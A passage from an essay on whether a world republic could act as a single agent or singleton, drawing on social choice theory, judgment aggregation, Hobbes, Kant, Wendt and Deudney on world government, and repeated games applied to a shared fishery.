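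In a cycle, the order of the votes can determine the outcome. If the chair first holds a vote between a ban and licensing, the ban wins and then loses to leaving the technology free. If the first vote is between licensing and leaving it free, licensing wins and then loses to a ban. If the first vote is between a ban and leaving it free, leaving it free wins and then loses to licensing. The chair can thus obtain any of the three policies without changing anybody's mind, so the result reflects the chair's choice of order and is poor evidence of what the parliament wanted.

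The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other ways of combining rankings have similar trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) states the result, no procedure for a finite number of people choosing among more than two options can meet five conditions:

- **Unrestricted domain.** The procedure works for every combination of individual rankings.
- **Social ordering.** It always ranks the options from better to worse, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
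- **Weak Pareto.** If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Nondictatorship.** There is no person whose strict preferences the group always shares, whatever the others prefer.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the individuals rank those two.

Independence plays much the same role here as systematicity in List and Pettit's theorem. Both conditions require the group to decide each item separately, but a ranking or a set of judgments has to be consistent as a whole.

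Relaxing the ordering condition slightly helps a republic only a little. Allan Gibbard considered procedures in which strict group preference must be transitive but indifference need not be, so a group might be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, yet prefer x to z. He showed that if we keep Arrow's other conditions, apart from the ban on dictators, the only such procedures are oligarchies in which each member has a veto. The group prefers one option to another whenever all the oligarchs do, and any oligarch can block a group preference by strictly preferring the opposite. A world republic in which each great power had a veto could work this way. It would avoid cycles, but it would have no preference on any question that divided the great powers, probably including the most dangerous questions.

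According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Arrow's impossibility arises because his framework doesn't allow comparisons of welfare between people. A ranking doesn't show whether the North would gain more from a ban than the South would lose. If a republic could make such comparisons, it could choose the policy with the highest total welfare, or the policy under which the worst-off person does best. Both methods always produce an ordering, and both satisfy versions of Arrow's other conditions. But the republic would have to measure everyone's gains and losses on a common scale, and the blocs would have a motive to exaggerate theirs.

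### What a republic can give up

List and Pettit think a group can keep its judgments consistent by giving up one of the theorem's conditions, as many groups already do.

The least disruptive way out is for the members' opinions to become more alike in structure. Suppose an odd number of members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all its supporters are on one side and all its opponents on the other. Majority voting then always gives the judgments of the member in the middle, which are consistent because they are one person's. The three council members cannot form such a line. In the order B, A, C, supporters and opponents are on separate sides for p and for q, but the only supporter of the ban stands between its two opponents. Discussion might bring opinions into line, but List and Pettit cite doubts about whether it does. This way out gives up universal domain, since the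 procedure works only while opinions line up, and a republic of billions with different religions, incomes and histories could not count on that.

The council could also vote only on p and q and derive the rest from the results. It would then ban the technology, against the wishes of two of its three members. This premise-based voting has the advantage that the council could give reasons for its decision, each with majority support. But it gives up systematicity, because the members' views on the ban no longer determine whether there is a ban.

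Members also have to agree on which questions are the premises. Some may find it easier to judge directly whether a ban would be wise, and let that guide their view of the danger. Premise-based voting can also reward insincerity. B opposes the ban because he thinks nobody could enforce it. If he falsely votes that the technology is harmless, p fails and so does the ban. The council would then officially call the technology safe, although two of its members believe it is dangerous.

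In the workers' case, premise-based voting overrides even a unanimous vote. A republic might want an exception for unanimity, but *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2007) identifies the logical connections among premises and conclusions under which the only procedures that respect unanimity on both are dictatorships or oligarchies.

Another method is to treat past decisions as fixed and derive new ones from them. If the council accepts p in January and q in March, it must impose the ban in June. But if it rejects the ban in January and accepts p in March, then in June it must deny q, although two of its three members believe q. The order of the questions can therefore change the policy even when the members and their opinions stay the same. Earlier majorities also gain power over later ones. Pettit accepts that a group may sometimes revise an old commitment,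 but he thinks nobody could take the group seriously if it did so whenever a commitment became inconvenient.

New information causes a further difficulty. In *Dynamically rational judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2022) ask whether a group reaches the same view if its members update their opinions before voting as it does if they vote first and the group then updates the result. In a climate version of their example, three members all deny that carbon dioxide has passed a certain level. Only one accepts that passing it would mean the Arctic ice melts by 2050, and only one other expects the ice to melt by then. The majority therefore denies all three propositions.

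Everybody then learns that carbon dioxide has passed the level. The member who accepted the link now expects the ice to melt, which makes a majority of two. But if the group merely updated its own earlier judgments, it would still expect the ice to survive, since it had denied the link. Dietrich and List prove that, when the questions are suitably connected, this kind of mismatch can arise under every rule that accepts a proposition once a fixed number of members, short of all of them, support it. They assume only that revision incorporates what is learned, changes nothing if that was already accepted, and keeps rational judgments rational. Premise-based rules can avoid the mismatch, but only if the group also revises its judgments by way of the premises.

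A republic could instead give an executive the final word. If one person's judgments always become the group's, the group is as consistent as that person. This gives up anonymity, because the result now depends on who holds which opinion. The loss is smaller if the executive steps in only when votes conflict, and smaller still if members can appeal to a court. Company directors have limited authority of this kind, and shareholders can revolt against it. But the more the executive decides, the closer the republic comes to the Hobbesian case in which one individual has many helpers.

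Requiring a very large majority would also prevent contradictions, but it would leave some questions open. With k connected propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, support from more than (k − 1)/k of the members is always enough to keep the accepted judgments consistent. The council has three such propositions, so it would need more than two-thirds, meaning all three members, and it would decide nothing about the danger, the enforcement or the ban. With ten connected propositions, it would need more than nine-tenths. A singleton could perhaps leave minor matters undecided, but failing to decide about a dangerous technology has the same practical effect as permitting it.

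### Does a consistent group have a mind of its own?

Pettit argues that a group which repairs its inconsistencies becomes an agent distinct from its members. A group with a purpose has to make judgments about how to pursue it, and sooner or later its past judgments will conflict with what the majority now thinks. The group cannot let many such conflicts stand, because actions based on contradictory judgments cannot all serve the same purpose, and people would stop believing that the group had one. It must therefore sometimes adopt a judgment that most or all of its members reject.

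In Pettit's example, if the workers vote on the premises, the chair can announce that the company intends to forgo the pay rise even though no worker yet intends it. The workers then form intentions to carry out the decision, so the company's intention helps produce theirs and does not consist of them. Pettit sees no reason to deny that such a group has judgments and intentions of its own, if these make rational sense over time. He also calls such groups persons because others can hold them to their word, though persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

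The argument distinguishes a government from its population. An opinion poll may find that people want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. It would be odd to accuse the population of contradicting itself, since each person may have a consistent view and nobody has undertaken to make the totals add up, but a party that promised all three would deserve the accusation. On Pettit's view, then, the agent in a world republic would be the organised body that keeps and repairs the record, not the sum of humanity's opinions.

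The gap between a group's verdict and its members' verdicts is weaker evidence of a group mind than the workers' case suggests. A pocket calculator can apply premise-based voting to a single set of ballots and produce a conclusion that every voter rejects, but this gives neither the calculator nor the voters a new mind. Pettit's argument depends on the group staying consistent over time. Voting on premises would not give a council that met once a mind of its own, but a council that kept returning to its record and correcting it would have a better claim to one.

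Flanagan (2018) raises a different objection, that a group cannot give first-person testimony. A person can report what she intends without describing what caused her to intend it, but an outsider seems able to identify a group's intention only through the members' attitudes and the procedures that determine it. Pettit could reply that outsiders can learn what the company will do from the chair's announcement. But the announcement counts only because the workers accept a rule authorizing the chair to make it, so Flanagan's objection has some force and makes group minds less like individual ones.

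The weakest step in the case for treating a world republic as one decision-maker is the claim that a group must be consistent because contradictions would do it too much harm. A party that contradicts itself loses voters to its rivals, and Pettit says it would become a laughing-stock. A singleton would have no rivals to punish it, though contradictory policies would still waste money and lives. Pettit also holds that members who do not vote on a decision may still endorse it by choosing not to leave or contest it when they could. Members of a world republic could not leave, so they could only contest its decisions. The pressure to repair contradictions would have to come from inside, through elections, courts and the press. Even then, under a separation of powers, each branch might be consistent with its own past decisions while contradicting the other branches.

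### Testing whether a country behaves like one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask whether treating a group as one rational agent predicts what it will do, rather than whether the group has a mind. Their practical concern is that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has, but the method applies to any group.

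One way to test whether a group counts as a single agent is to compare two causal models. The detailed model includes every member, and the simple one replaces the members with a single agent that pursues a goal. The simple model has to match the detailed one both when the group is left alone and when somebody intervenes, for instance by taxing an activity or changing people's preferences. This requirement rules out models that merely describe past behaviour. The agent must also be non-trivial, meaning that its policy differs in at least two sets of circumstances. Otherwise anything would qualify, because a goal that gives every outcome zero reward fits any behaviour.

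People can share a goal and still fail this test. Suppose two people each receive 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If each expects the other to choose 0, neither gains by switching alone, so both may keep choosing 0. A single agent choosing for both would always take option 1. The simple model therefore fails when each person only responds to what the other is doing, but it succeeds if each chooses on the correct assumption that the other will adapt.

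Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent if it meets three conditions. First, every part of the group keeps the same policy however the rest of the system works. The policy may respond to inputs, as an official's rulebook prescribes different answers to different applications, but the official never rewrites the rulebook when its effects change. Second, the simple model keeps separate all the inputs that the parts can tell apart. Third, every change in the simple model corresponds to some possible change in the detailed one.

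The condition about inputs rules out cases in which the state only seems to change how it responds. Suppose officials have one fixed response to floods and another to droughts, and both count as "emergencies" in the simple model. If droughts become more common, the state's usual response to an emergency will seem to change, though no official has changed anything. The proposition is a problem for a version of Bostrom's moral code whose followers apply fixed rules whatever happens. A republic could avoid this problem because its legislators can change its laws when circumstances change.

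#### Five countries and their pollution

To see how much the voting system matters, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The number a measures the benefit of polluting, b how quickly that benefit falls away as pollution rises, and d the harm from the world total. All three numbers vary from citizen to citizen. The simple model assumes that each country has a utility function of the same form, with its own values A, B and D. A country that maximises this function, given what the others do, will choose

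q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

The experimenters then lowered citizens' values of *a* by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign against pollution might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to work out how each one altered the countries' utility functions, and tested the resulting predictions on 500 new changes. As a baseline, they predicted that pollution would stay at its level before any intervention. They repeated this for three voting mechanisms.

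Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report how much they value each level of pollution, and the country chooses the level with the highest total value. Payments between citizens make honest reporting the best strategy. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels. Under the random dictator method, a lottery picks one citizen from each country, and that citizen's utility function determines the country's choice.

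| Mechanism | Error of the country-as-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting was certain to succeed, because the sum of many utility functions of the assumed form has the same form. Each country therefore maximises a function of the kind that the simple model gives it, and the remaining error comes from estimation. Jørgensen and colleagues call the mechanism unrealistic, since it requires people to report their exact utilities and pay one another based on those reports.

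The result for median voting is more informative, because the middle citizen's choice came close to following the assumed formula as preferences changed, even though nothing guaranteed that it would. Median voting is also much closer to what a real republic could do, because it needs no payments and no measurement of how strongly people feel.

Despite the result in the last row, a dictatorship can still count as an agent, because the country follows one coherent utility function once the lottery has picked a citizen. The model fails because it includes information about how citizens' preferences have changed but not about whose preferences will count. A permanent dictator whose utility function was known would be easy to predict.

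Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five separate agents rather than a world republic, although the same algebra would apply if all 1,000 citizens voted together under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves. They present the simulation as a proof of concept and say that they preferred simplicity to realism. Their citizens vote on a single number, and each has one preferred level and likes other levels less the further they are from it. Such preferences cannot produce a Condorcet cycle, and a single question cannot produce a discursive dilemma. The good results therefore support the idea that a republic can act as one agent on a question of degree, such as how much to pollute, but they do not extend to a parliament that must make hundreds of connected decisions.

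Parties could make a real republic's decisions more or less coherent. A governing party can offer voters a programme whose parts fit together, and so make the state more coherent than its electorate. A coalition may make the state less coherent if each partner gets the policy it cares about most and nobody checks whether the policies are compatible. Somebody also has to decide which questions come to a vote and in what order. In the three-bloc parliament the chair decides this, so citizens' preferences alone are not enough to predict the outcome.

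Changes of government make a republic a little like the random dictator, since each government may have coherent aims but the aims depend on who wins. For example, a state that ratified a disarmament treaty under one government and withdrew under the next could be consistent within each term, but its treaty partners still could not rely on it. Elections are easier to predict than a lottery, though, and most governments keep most of their predecessors' laws. The model also covers only equilibria, so it leaves out the period in which a new government and its opponents are still adjusting to each other.

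## Would a world republic have the powers a singleton needs?

A world parliament could vote consistently and still be disobeyed. Bostrom also requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. But people who found republics usually try to keep supreme power away from any one person or office, so it is unclear whether a republic designed to divide power could, as a whole, have these abilities.

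### Hobbes and the single voice

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic account of how a group of people can hold power as one. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a multitude becomes one person when every member authorises the same representative to act for them. The members still differ from one another, and they are one only because they share a representative whose acts each of them must treat as their own. The representative may be an assembly, in which case Hobbes counts the majority's decision as the decision of all.

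Hobbes made an exception for assemblies in which every member can veto what all the others decide. He thought such a body represents nobody, because it will often fail to decide the most important questions, especially in wartime. By this standard, a world council that gave each great power a veto would not make humanity one person.

In Hobbes's view, people accept a representative because even the weak can kill the strong, so everyone is safer under a "common power". In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt notes that Hobbes did not extend this argument to states, which are harder to destroy than people. Nuclear weapons weaken that exception, since one attack can now destroy a country. But they also deter attack, because an aggressor can expect to be destroyed in retaliation. States may therefore prefer a nuclear stand-off to a common government,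 as they did in the Cold War.

Wendt also finds that Hobbes gives better reasons for obeying an existing state than for creating one. Until a common power exists, countries are in the position of Bostrom's two nuclear rivals, and none can safely disarm first. Once they had created that power, its armed soldiers and police could threaten one another, with nobody above them to keep the peace. Hobbes cannot answer that the sovereign will restrain them, because the sovereign's authority depends on their obedience.

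A world republic could own every missile on Earth and still lack the first of Bostrom's powers if the crews ignored its orders. In 1786, for example, the Massachusetts militia refused to suppress a rebellion of indebted farmers led by Daniel Shays.

### Kant's world republic and its substitute

Immanuel Kant asked in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) how states could escape the lawless condition Hobbes described. States without a common law judge their own cases, and a treaty may end one war without removing the threat of the next. Kant thought the only full solution reason allowed was for states to accept public laws backed by force, as individuals had done, and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone on Earth. He called this the positive idea of a world republic.

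But states did not want a world republic, so Kant proposed a lasting and expanding league to prevent war instead. The league would protect its members' freedom without having any of the powers of a state, and no member would have to submit to coercive laws. It would lack both of the powers a singleton needs, and Kant warned that war could always break out again.

He had further reasons for not insisting on the republic. He argued that many nations in one state would become a single nation, leaving nothing for a law between nations to govern. This is true by definition and does not show that a world republic is impossible or undesirable. He also held that nobody may force a state under a wider constitution, because a state already has a lawful constitution of its own, unlike a person in the state of nature.

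Kant's best-known fear was of a universal monarchy, in which one power has overrun the rest. He argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such a monarchy would become a soulless despotism and finally collapse into anarchy. He did not say that a republic formed by consent would end the same way, but his argument about territory would apply to it too. That argument implies that a world government could crush freedom and still be too weak to hold together.

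Wendt replies that modern technology allows a government to project force across the whole planet. In the lecture *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, Wendt (2015) adds the example of India, a long-standing democracy of more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages. India is good evidence that size alone does not produce despotism, but weaker evidence about a world republic, because India has always had neighbours and rivals.

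### Who decides last?

Republics divide power because those who protect citizens can also threaten them. John Locke wrote that a person is worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 separate men. Kant considered a government republican only if it separated the executive from the legislature, since rulers who both make and carry out the laws can pass off their private will as the public's. He thought a well-designed constitution could govern even a nation of rational devils, because the selfishness of each would check that of the others.

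Federalism leaves some decisions to the provinces, courts can strike down laws, and vetoes let one office block another. Hobbes thought that such arrangements could not amount to a state. He argued that if two offices share supreme power, either one can overrule the other and is the real sovereign, or neither can and a serious dispute between them cannot be settled lawfully. Hannah Arendt, a twentieth-century political theorist, saw the same arrangements as an achievement. She believed that sovereignty and tyranny were the same thing, and she credited the American founders with abolishing sovereignty inside the republic.

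Bostrom requires a single agency at the top, but an agency can consist of several offices. A world republic on the American model could therefore meet his requirement even if Arendt is right about the United States, though her view might seem to leave such a republic without a highest level. Wendt's definition of a monopoly of force similarly allows several controllers, provided they cannot decide independently and always operate as a "team", which need not have a single head.

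One way to tell a team from a set of rivals is to look at what happens when its members disagree. If the president of a republic vetoes a bill, the old law stays in force, and citizens, police and judges continue to obey it. The republic still has a common rule, so the veto is part of how one body decides. If a permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution about a war, there is often no common decision, and the fighting states do as they please.

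Emergencies are harder because existing law may not cover them. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning what to do when the rules give no clear answer. Wendt adopts this definition and concludes that American sovereignty over the use of force lies with the executive. Suppose a province of a world republic were breeding a lethal virus. The president orders troops to destroy the laboratory, a court forbids it, and the legislature is split. The republic still has a highest level of decision-making if the constitution settles whose order holds until the dispute is over and the troops comply, but not if each regiment obeys the office it prefers.

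The American founders faced a version of this problem when they considered having two executives at once, like the consuls of ancient Rome. The Roman defeat at Cannae persuaded them that an army in the field needs one commander, so they gave military command to one person, although they divided most other powers.

### Deudney's mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that a supreme ruler and anarchy, which in his field means the absence of any authority above the states, are not the only options. *The Philadelphian system* (1995), his study of the early United States, describes a third structure, which he calls "negarchy", in which the parts restrain one another so thoroughly that none can dominate and none is fully independent. His example is the American Union between 1787 and 1861. The Union had no monopoly of legitimate violence, so it was not fully a state, but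 its members had too little autonomy to form a system of separate states.

Deudney thinks nuclear weapons call for a similar structure. *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025) describes his proposal, in which the world would reduce its arsenals, slow the procedures for using them, and require several separate authorities to agree before anyone could fire. It would not hand the weapons to a central government, which could then turn them on everybody else. In an interview with Deudney, Luis Cabrera mentions one possible arrangement, in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes so that neither it nor any country could launch alone.

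A negarchy might be able to prevent its members from attacking one another, yet fail against a threat that required a prompt joint decision. Failing to act does little harm with nuclear weapons, because not firing is usually the safe outcome, but an approaching asteroid would require action. Jebari and Adler cite the astronomer Carl Sagan, who argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction if no global institutions existed to foster trust. Presumably, whoever could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Shared control would guard against that misuse, but it could also let a single key-holder block a deflection that the world needed.

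A world republic would also need the consent of every nuclear power. A government that expected its rivals to control the shared institutions would have the same reason to refuse that Stalin had for rejecting the Baruch plan.

### Wendt's inevitable world state

Wendt believes that arrangements short of a world state cannot last. He follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence in a society. Three things would have to change before the world had such an organisation:

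- Countries would no longer routinely see one another as physical threats, and would expect to settle their disputes peacefully.
- If one country were attacked, all the others would respond as if the attack threatened them too.
- A common procedure would produce binding and legitimate decisions about the use of force, and countries would have to comply.

Wendt's definition of a state also requires it to be able to act consistently as a single agent. He thinks this is possible only if its members see themselves as a "we" and subordinate their private judgment to the group. But his world state could be very decentralised, relying on national armies and having no single leader, as long as it could make binding decisions and enforce them.

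His lecture goes further and suggests that countries could keep control of taxation, education and culture. This minimal world state would have the first of Bostrom's powers but perhaps not the second, which includes taxation. A body with the final say over all organised violence could probably collect taxes if it tried, but it would be taking authority reserved to the countries, and their armies might not help it.

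#### Why he thinks it will come

Two pressures drive the process in Wendt's theory. States that fear one another compete to build better weapons and copy whatever works, so war becomes steadily more destructive. People and groups also want recognition, which means they want others to accept that they have a standing of their own and that there are limits on how anyone may treat them. Wendt takes this idea from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who argued that a master gets little satisfaction from a slave's respect, because recognition is worth having only from someone whose own worth we acknowledge. Those who lack recognition will struggle for it, so unequal orders are unstable in the long run.

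Wendt's theory has five stages. States begin as enemies that recognise no rights in one another. They then accept each other's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, later give up war, then promise to defend one another, and finally form a world state. Kant stopped at a voluntary league, so Wendt has to argue separately for the last step. Wendt argues that a league would be unstable because a member could leave and rearm, and even a loyal member would keep the right to decide for itself whom to fight. Its neighbours' safety would then depend on its goodwill, whereas recognition is secure only when somebody can enforce it.

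Wendt guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, though his argument doesn't depend on the date. In his lecture, he supports the trend with an estimate that the number of independent political units has fallen from 600,000 in the distant past to fewer than 200. The number has risen since 1945, but he counts this as support too, because former colonies had to win recognition before they could willingly join anything larger. His theory is hard to test because it treats both mergers and break-ups as progress.

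#### Objections

*Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon 2005) disputes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt is a constructivist, and constructivists hold that states' interests depend on ideas that people can change. Shannon argues that a constructivist should therefore claim only that a world state is possible. Wendt allows that human choices affect how and how fast a world state forms, but this does not explain why people could not choose to stop at a league and maintain it.

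The great powers are a larger obstacle, since they have the most freedom to lose. Wendt concedes that nobody could force the United States to join. He expects the spread of destructive weapons to make staying outside more dangerous, and he thinks Americans will eventually want recognition that others give freely. The argument from weapons is stronger, because powerful states have put up with grudging recognition for centuries and Wendt offers little reason to think they will stop.

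A further difficulty is that, on Wendt's account, a person or state gains its identity through recognition by somebody else, and a world state would have nobody outside it. He answers that its own members could recognise it, and that it could define itself against its violent past, as Germany does against the Nazi state. A reply to his lecture, published by the World Government Research Network, argues that this would probably not be enough to inspire loyalty, and that a world without enemies would also lack deep attachments and anything to which people could devote themselves. If that is right, the "we" that Wendt requires might never form.

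### Four unions compared

Existing unions have some of the powers a world republic would need. The table compares three of these unions with an imagined world federation that has a monopoly on major weapons.

| Union | Who can tax? | Who can coerce? | Who can leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Only the member states; they owe the UN dues | Member states, with the Security Council's authorisation unless a permanent member vetoes it | The Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia withdrew in 1965 and returned in 1966 |
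| European Union | Mainly the member states, which must agree unanimously on the Union's sources of revenue | Member states hold the armies and police; the Union's court can fine them | Any member, as Britain did in 2020 |
| United States before 1861 | Congress and the states | The federal army and the state militias | Disputed |
| United States after 1865 | Congress and the states | The federal government has the final say | No state acting alone |
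| World federation | The federation, at least to pay for its forces, and the provinces | The federation holds all major weapons; provinces keep police and light arms | No province without the federation's consent |

The United Nations has neither of a singleton's powers. Its veto protects five of the states most able to threaten everybody else. Wendt sees the beginnings of a collective authority in the practice of asking the Security Council to approve the use of force, as happened over the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya. But he acknowledges that great powers did not always ask, citing Kosovo and Iraq. The Council has some influence over states that can go to war without its approval, but it does not control them.

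In 2003, Wendt wrote that the European Union was already close to meeting his requirements for a state regionally, and that a completed version covering the globe would be a world state. Much depends on that completion because, as he later observed, the Union's members have been least willing to give up control of their armed forces. The right to leave matters even more. When Britain left, the Union became smaller but otherwise continued as before. But if a large country left a worldwide union and took its army with it, the world would again have two independent powers within reach of each other, and there would be no singleton.

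The United States is the most instructive case because the Union's powers were uncertain for seventy years. Congress could tax, govern the western territories and admit new states, and the last two powers are close to what Bostrom means by territorial allocation. The federal government had less control over force, and had to call out the militias of several states to put down the Whiskey Rebellion of 1794, a revolt against a tax on spirits. The quarrel over slavery in the new territories later helped lead eleven states to declare that they had left the Union.

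The Union of 1860 had the means to become supreme, but it was not yet securely so. The North's victory in the Civil War suggests that the Union could prevent threats to its supremacy. But the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers when the crisis began, and many of its officers joined the other side. The government had to create most of the force it used, in a war that lasted four years and killed several hundred thousand people. The historian James McPherson points out that Americans generally treated "United States" as a plural noun before the war and as a singular one after it. In 1869, the Supreme Court held in *Texas v. White* that a state could not secede on its own.

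Deudney's main example of mutual restraint ended in civil war, which is awkward for his argument. This history suggests that mutual restraint is least reliable when the parties disagree about something neither will give up. It does not refute him, because slavery divided the Union far more deeply than most questions divide a federation.

The world federation comes closest to having both powers. If a province tried to secede with rifles and police cars, the federation could respond with aircraft and missiles. But it would keep its monopoly on major weapons only as long as it had identified every kind. Building a missile takes a large industry, but making a dangerous virus may take only a laboratory, so the federation would have to inspect a great many ordinary buildings.

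Holding the federation together might also make it less of a republic. An essay on nuclear weapons published by the World Government Research Network quotes Cabrera's warning that rapid integration could lead to widespread secessionist conflict. Pressure to secede, or to break agreements on nuclear weapons, could then push the global institutions towards the concentrated hierarchy that people had feared from the start. The risk would be lower in a federation that grew slowly and whose members had learned to trust its courts.

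### A singleton confined to catastrophes

Perhaps a global body could do without sovereignty if it had only one task. A reader makes this proposal in the discussion below *Singleton*, an online essay that weighs the safety gained from a world government against the danger of permanent tyranny. The reader asks whether a "non-sovereign singleton", limited to controlling existential risks, could leave countries more diverse and make totalitarian rule less likely. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

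The proposal starts from the fact that organisations can collect taxes without being sovereign. The medieval Catholic Church received tithes from peasants across Europe while their kingdoms fought one another. The reader also notes that nuclear powers have fought wars without using nuclear weapons, so countries might accept limits on the worst technologies even while enemies in other respects.

Suppose each country contains people who care about existential risk and people who do not. Humanity is safe if the first group firmly controls the second in every country. It may also be safe if the first group is weaker in some countries, as long as the whole world can see dangerous activities and outside countries can help stop and punish offenders. A global body would be most useful in this second situation, because it could run the monitoring and organise the response.

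The difficulty appears when a powerful government is itself the offender, for example by closing its laboratories to inspectors. If the global body can force the government to open them, the body has the final word on dangerous research and the government is no longer fully sovereign. Otherwise, the body is a useful treaty organisation in a multipolar order. Calling the body "non-sovereign" can at most mean that it has no authority outside its one task.

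Even this limited authority could grow. Inspectors looking for engineered viruses would need access to hospitals, universities and drug companies, and somebody would have to decide which new technologies counted as catastrophic. The global body could extend its own powers if it made that decision, while the countries could exempt weapons they wanted to keep if the decision were theirs. An independent court might keep both in check, but only if the troops obeyed it.

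The proposal would also fail Bostrom's second condition unless control of dangerous technology counted as control over the "major features" of the world. Taxes alone would not be enough. The medieval Church collected a tenth of many people's income but could not stop their rulers from going to war.

### A world system of governance

Jebari and Adler predict that humanity will probably unite under some form of global order, which they call a world system of governance. They define it as a system that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, settle disputes through an authority its members see as legitimate, and make international cooperation much easier. Either a loose union of sovereign states or a world state with a monopoly of force could qualify.

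They want to know whether the present is a "time of perils", a period of high extinction risk that will end if humanity survives it. The answer affects how long a future humanity can expect. Toby Ord puts the chance of human extinction or irreversible social collapse in this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed the same in every century, the chance of such a catastrophe within a thousand years would be

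1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

or 84%. A global order could lower the risk by preventing wars between great powers and ending their arms races, including races to develop bioweapons and AI.

The philosopher David Thorstad argued that unity would help only modestly. A world government would care about all of humanity, while the United States cares mainly about the 4.2% who live there, so a world government's incentive to prevent extinction would be only about twenty times as strong. Jebari and Adler answer that unity would also remove the rivalry that leads states to build dangerous weapons. This seems right, but only if the system ends the rivalry, which a loose union might not do.

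Their forecast draws on three schools of thought in international relations. Some realists, who stress states' need for security, think that nuclear weapons make separate states obsolete. Liberals expect trade, institutions and democracy to bind countries together, and global trade did grow from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. The forecast takes the idea of a struggle for recognition from Wendt's constructivism. The agreement among the three is weaker than it looks, because they predict different outcomes. Deudney expects shared restraints on weapons, liberals expect a dense union of states, and Wendt thinks that any such union will break down or turn into a world state.

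John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, doubts that any of this will happen. He argues that institutions serve the powerful states that create them, so no state that values its independence will submit to them. He also argues that oceans prevent any one country from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, satellites and cyberattacks have made oceans less of a barrier. They leave his argument about institutions for others to answer, although it is the more serious one for a republic, which would have to form by consent.

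If the purpose is to keep people alive, a union in which war has become virtually impossible is as good as a world state. But if the union's members kept the right to leave, raise their own taxes and command their own armies, only the world state would be a singleton.

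## If many agents avoid every tragedy of the commons, have they become one?

Countries that keep their own armies and taxes might still share the world's fish, orbits and atmosphere as sensibly as a world state would. They could then solve global coordination problems, the one ability that Bostrom says all singletons share, although each country would go on deciding for itself. Game theory explains how separate powers can cooperate this well and what they may lack even then.

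### Ten powers and a fishery

Suppose ten powers share a fishery. Each year, every power either keeps to a quota or takes one extra unit of fish. An extra unit raises the taker's payoff by 3, but the damage to the stock lowers the payoff of each of the ten powers by 1. The taker therefore gains 2, while the group as a whole loses 7.

If all ten take, each gains 3 and loses 10, ending at −7. If all refrain, each ends at 0. But each power does better by 2 if it takes, whatever the others do. So in a single year, ten sensible powers will damage a fishery that they all want to keep.

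The powers will meet again next year, however, and this can change what is sensible. A discount factor, written δ, measures how much they care about the future. If δ is 0.5, a gain next year is worth half as much to a power as the same gain now. Suppose each power refrains as long as everyone has always refrained, but takes every year once anybody has broken the pattern. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. A power that takes gains 2 at once and loses 7 in every later year, so it does better to refrain if

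2 ≤ 7(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 7δ/(1 − δ)

This holds whenever δ is at least 2/9, so the powers could value next year at less than a quarter of this one and still leave the fish alone. The threat is also credible, because once all the others are taking fish, each power does best by taking them too.

The others might miss a breach, since catches at sea are easy to hide and fish stocks vary from year to year. Suppose they detect each breach with probability p and never learn of the ones they miss. With a discount factor of 0.5, the expected future loss from a breach is 7p, so restraint holds if p is at least 2/7, or about 29%, which even fairly poor inspection would achieve. But if a breach were worth 8 to the offender instead of 2, p would have to exceed 1, so even perfect inspection would not deter it. A secret weapons programme that promised victory over everyone else might be this tempting.

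### Many stable patterns

Lecture notes from Ohio State University's *Repeated Games* describe repetition as essentially a substitute for binding agreements. By dealing with each other repeatedly, the ten powers can reach the same result as a treaty without signing one.

The general result behind this is the folk theorem. Sadler's lecture slides, *Repeated Games*, state that if the players are patient enough, the repeated game has an equilibrium for any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives each player more than the others could hold that player down to. In the fishery, the others can hold a power down to −7, so almost any outcome that gives every power more than −7 can last. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) showed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a similar range of outcomes is possible in a long but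 finite game if the players are slightly unsure of one another's payoffs.

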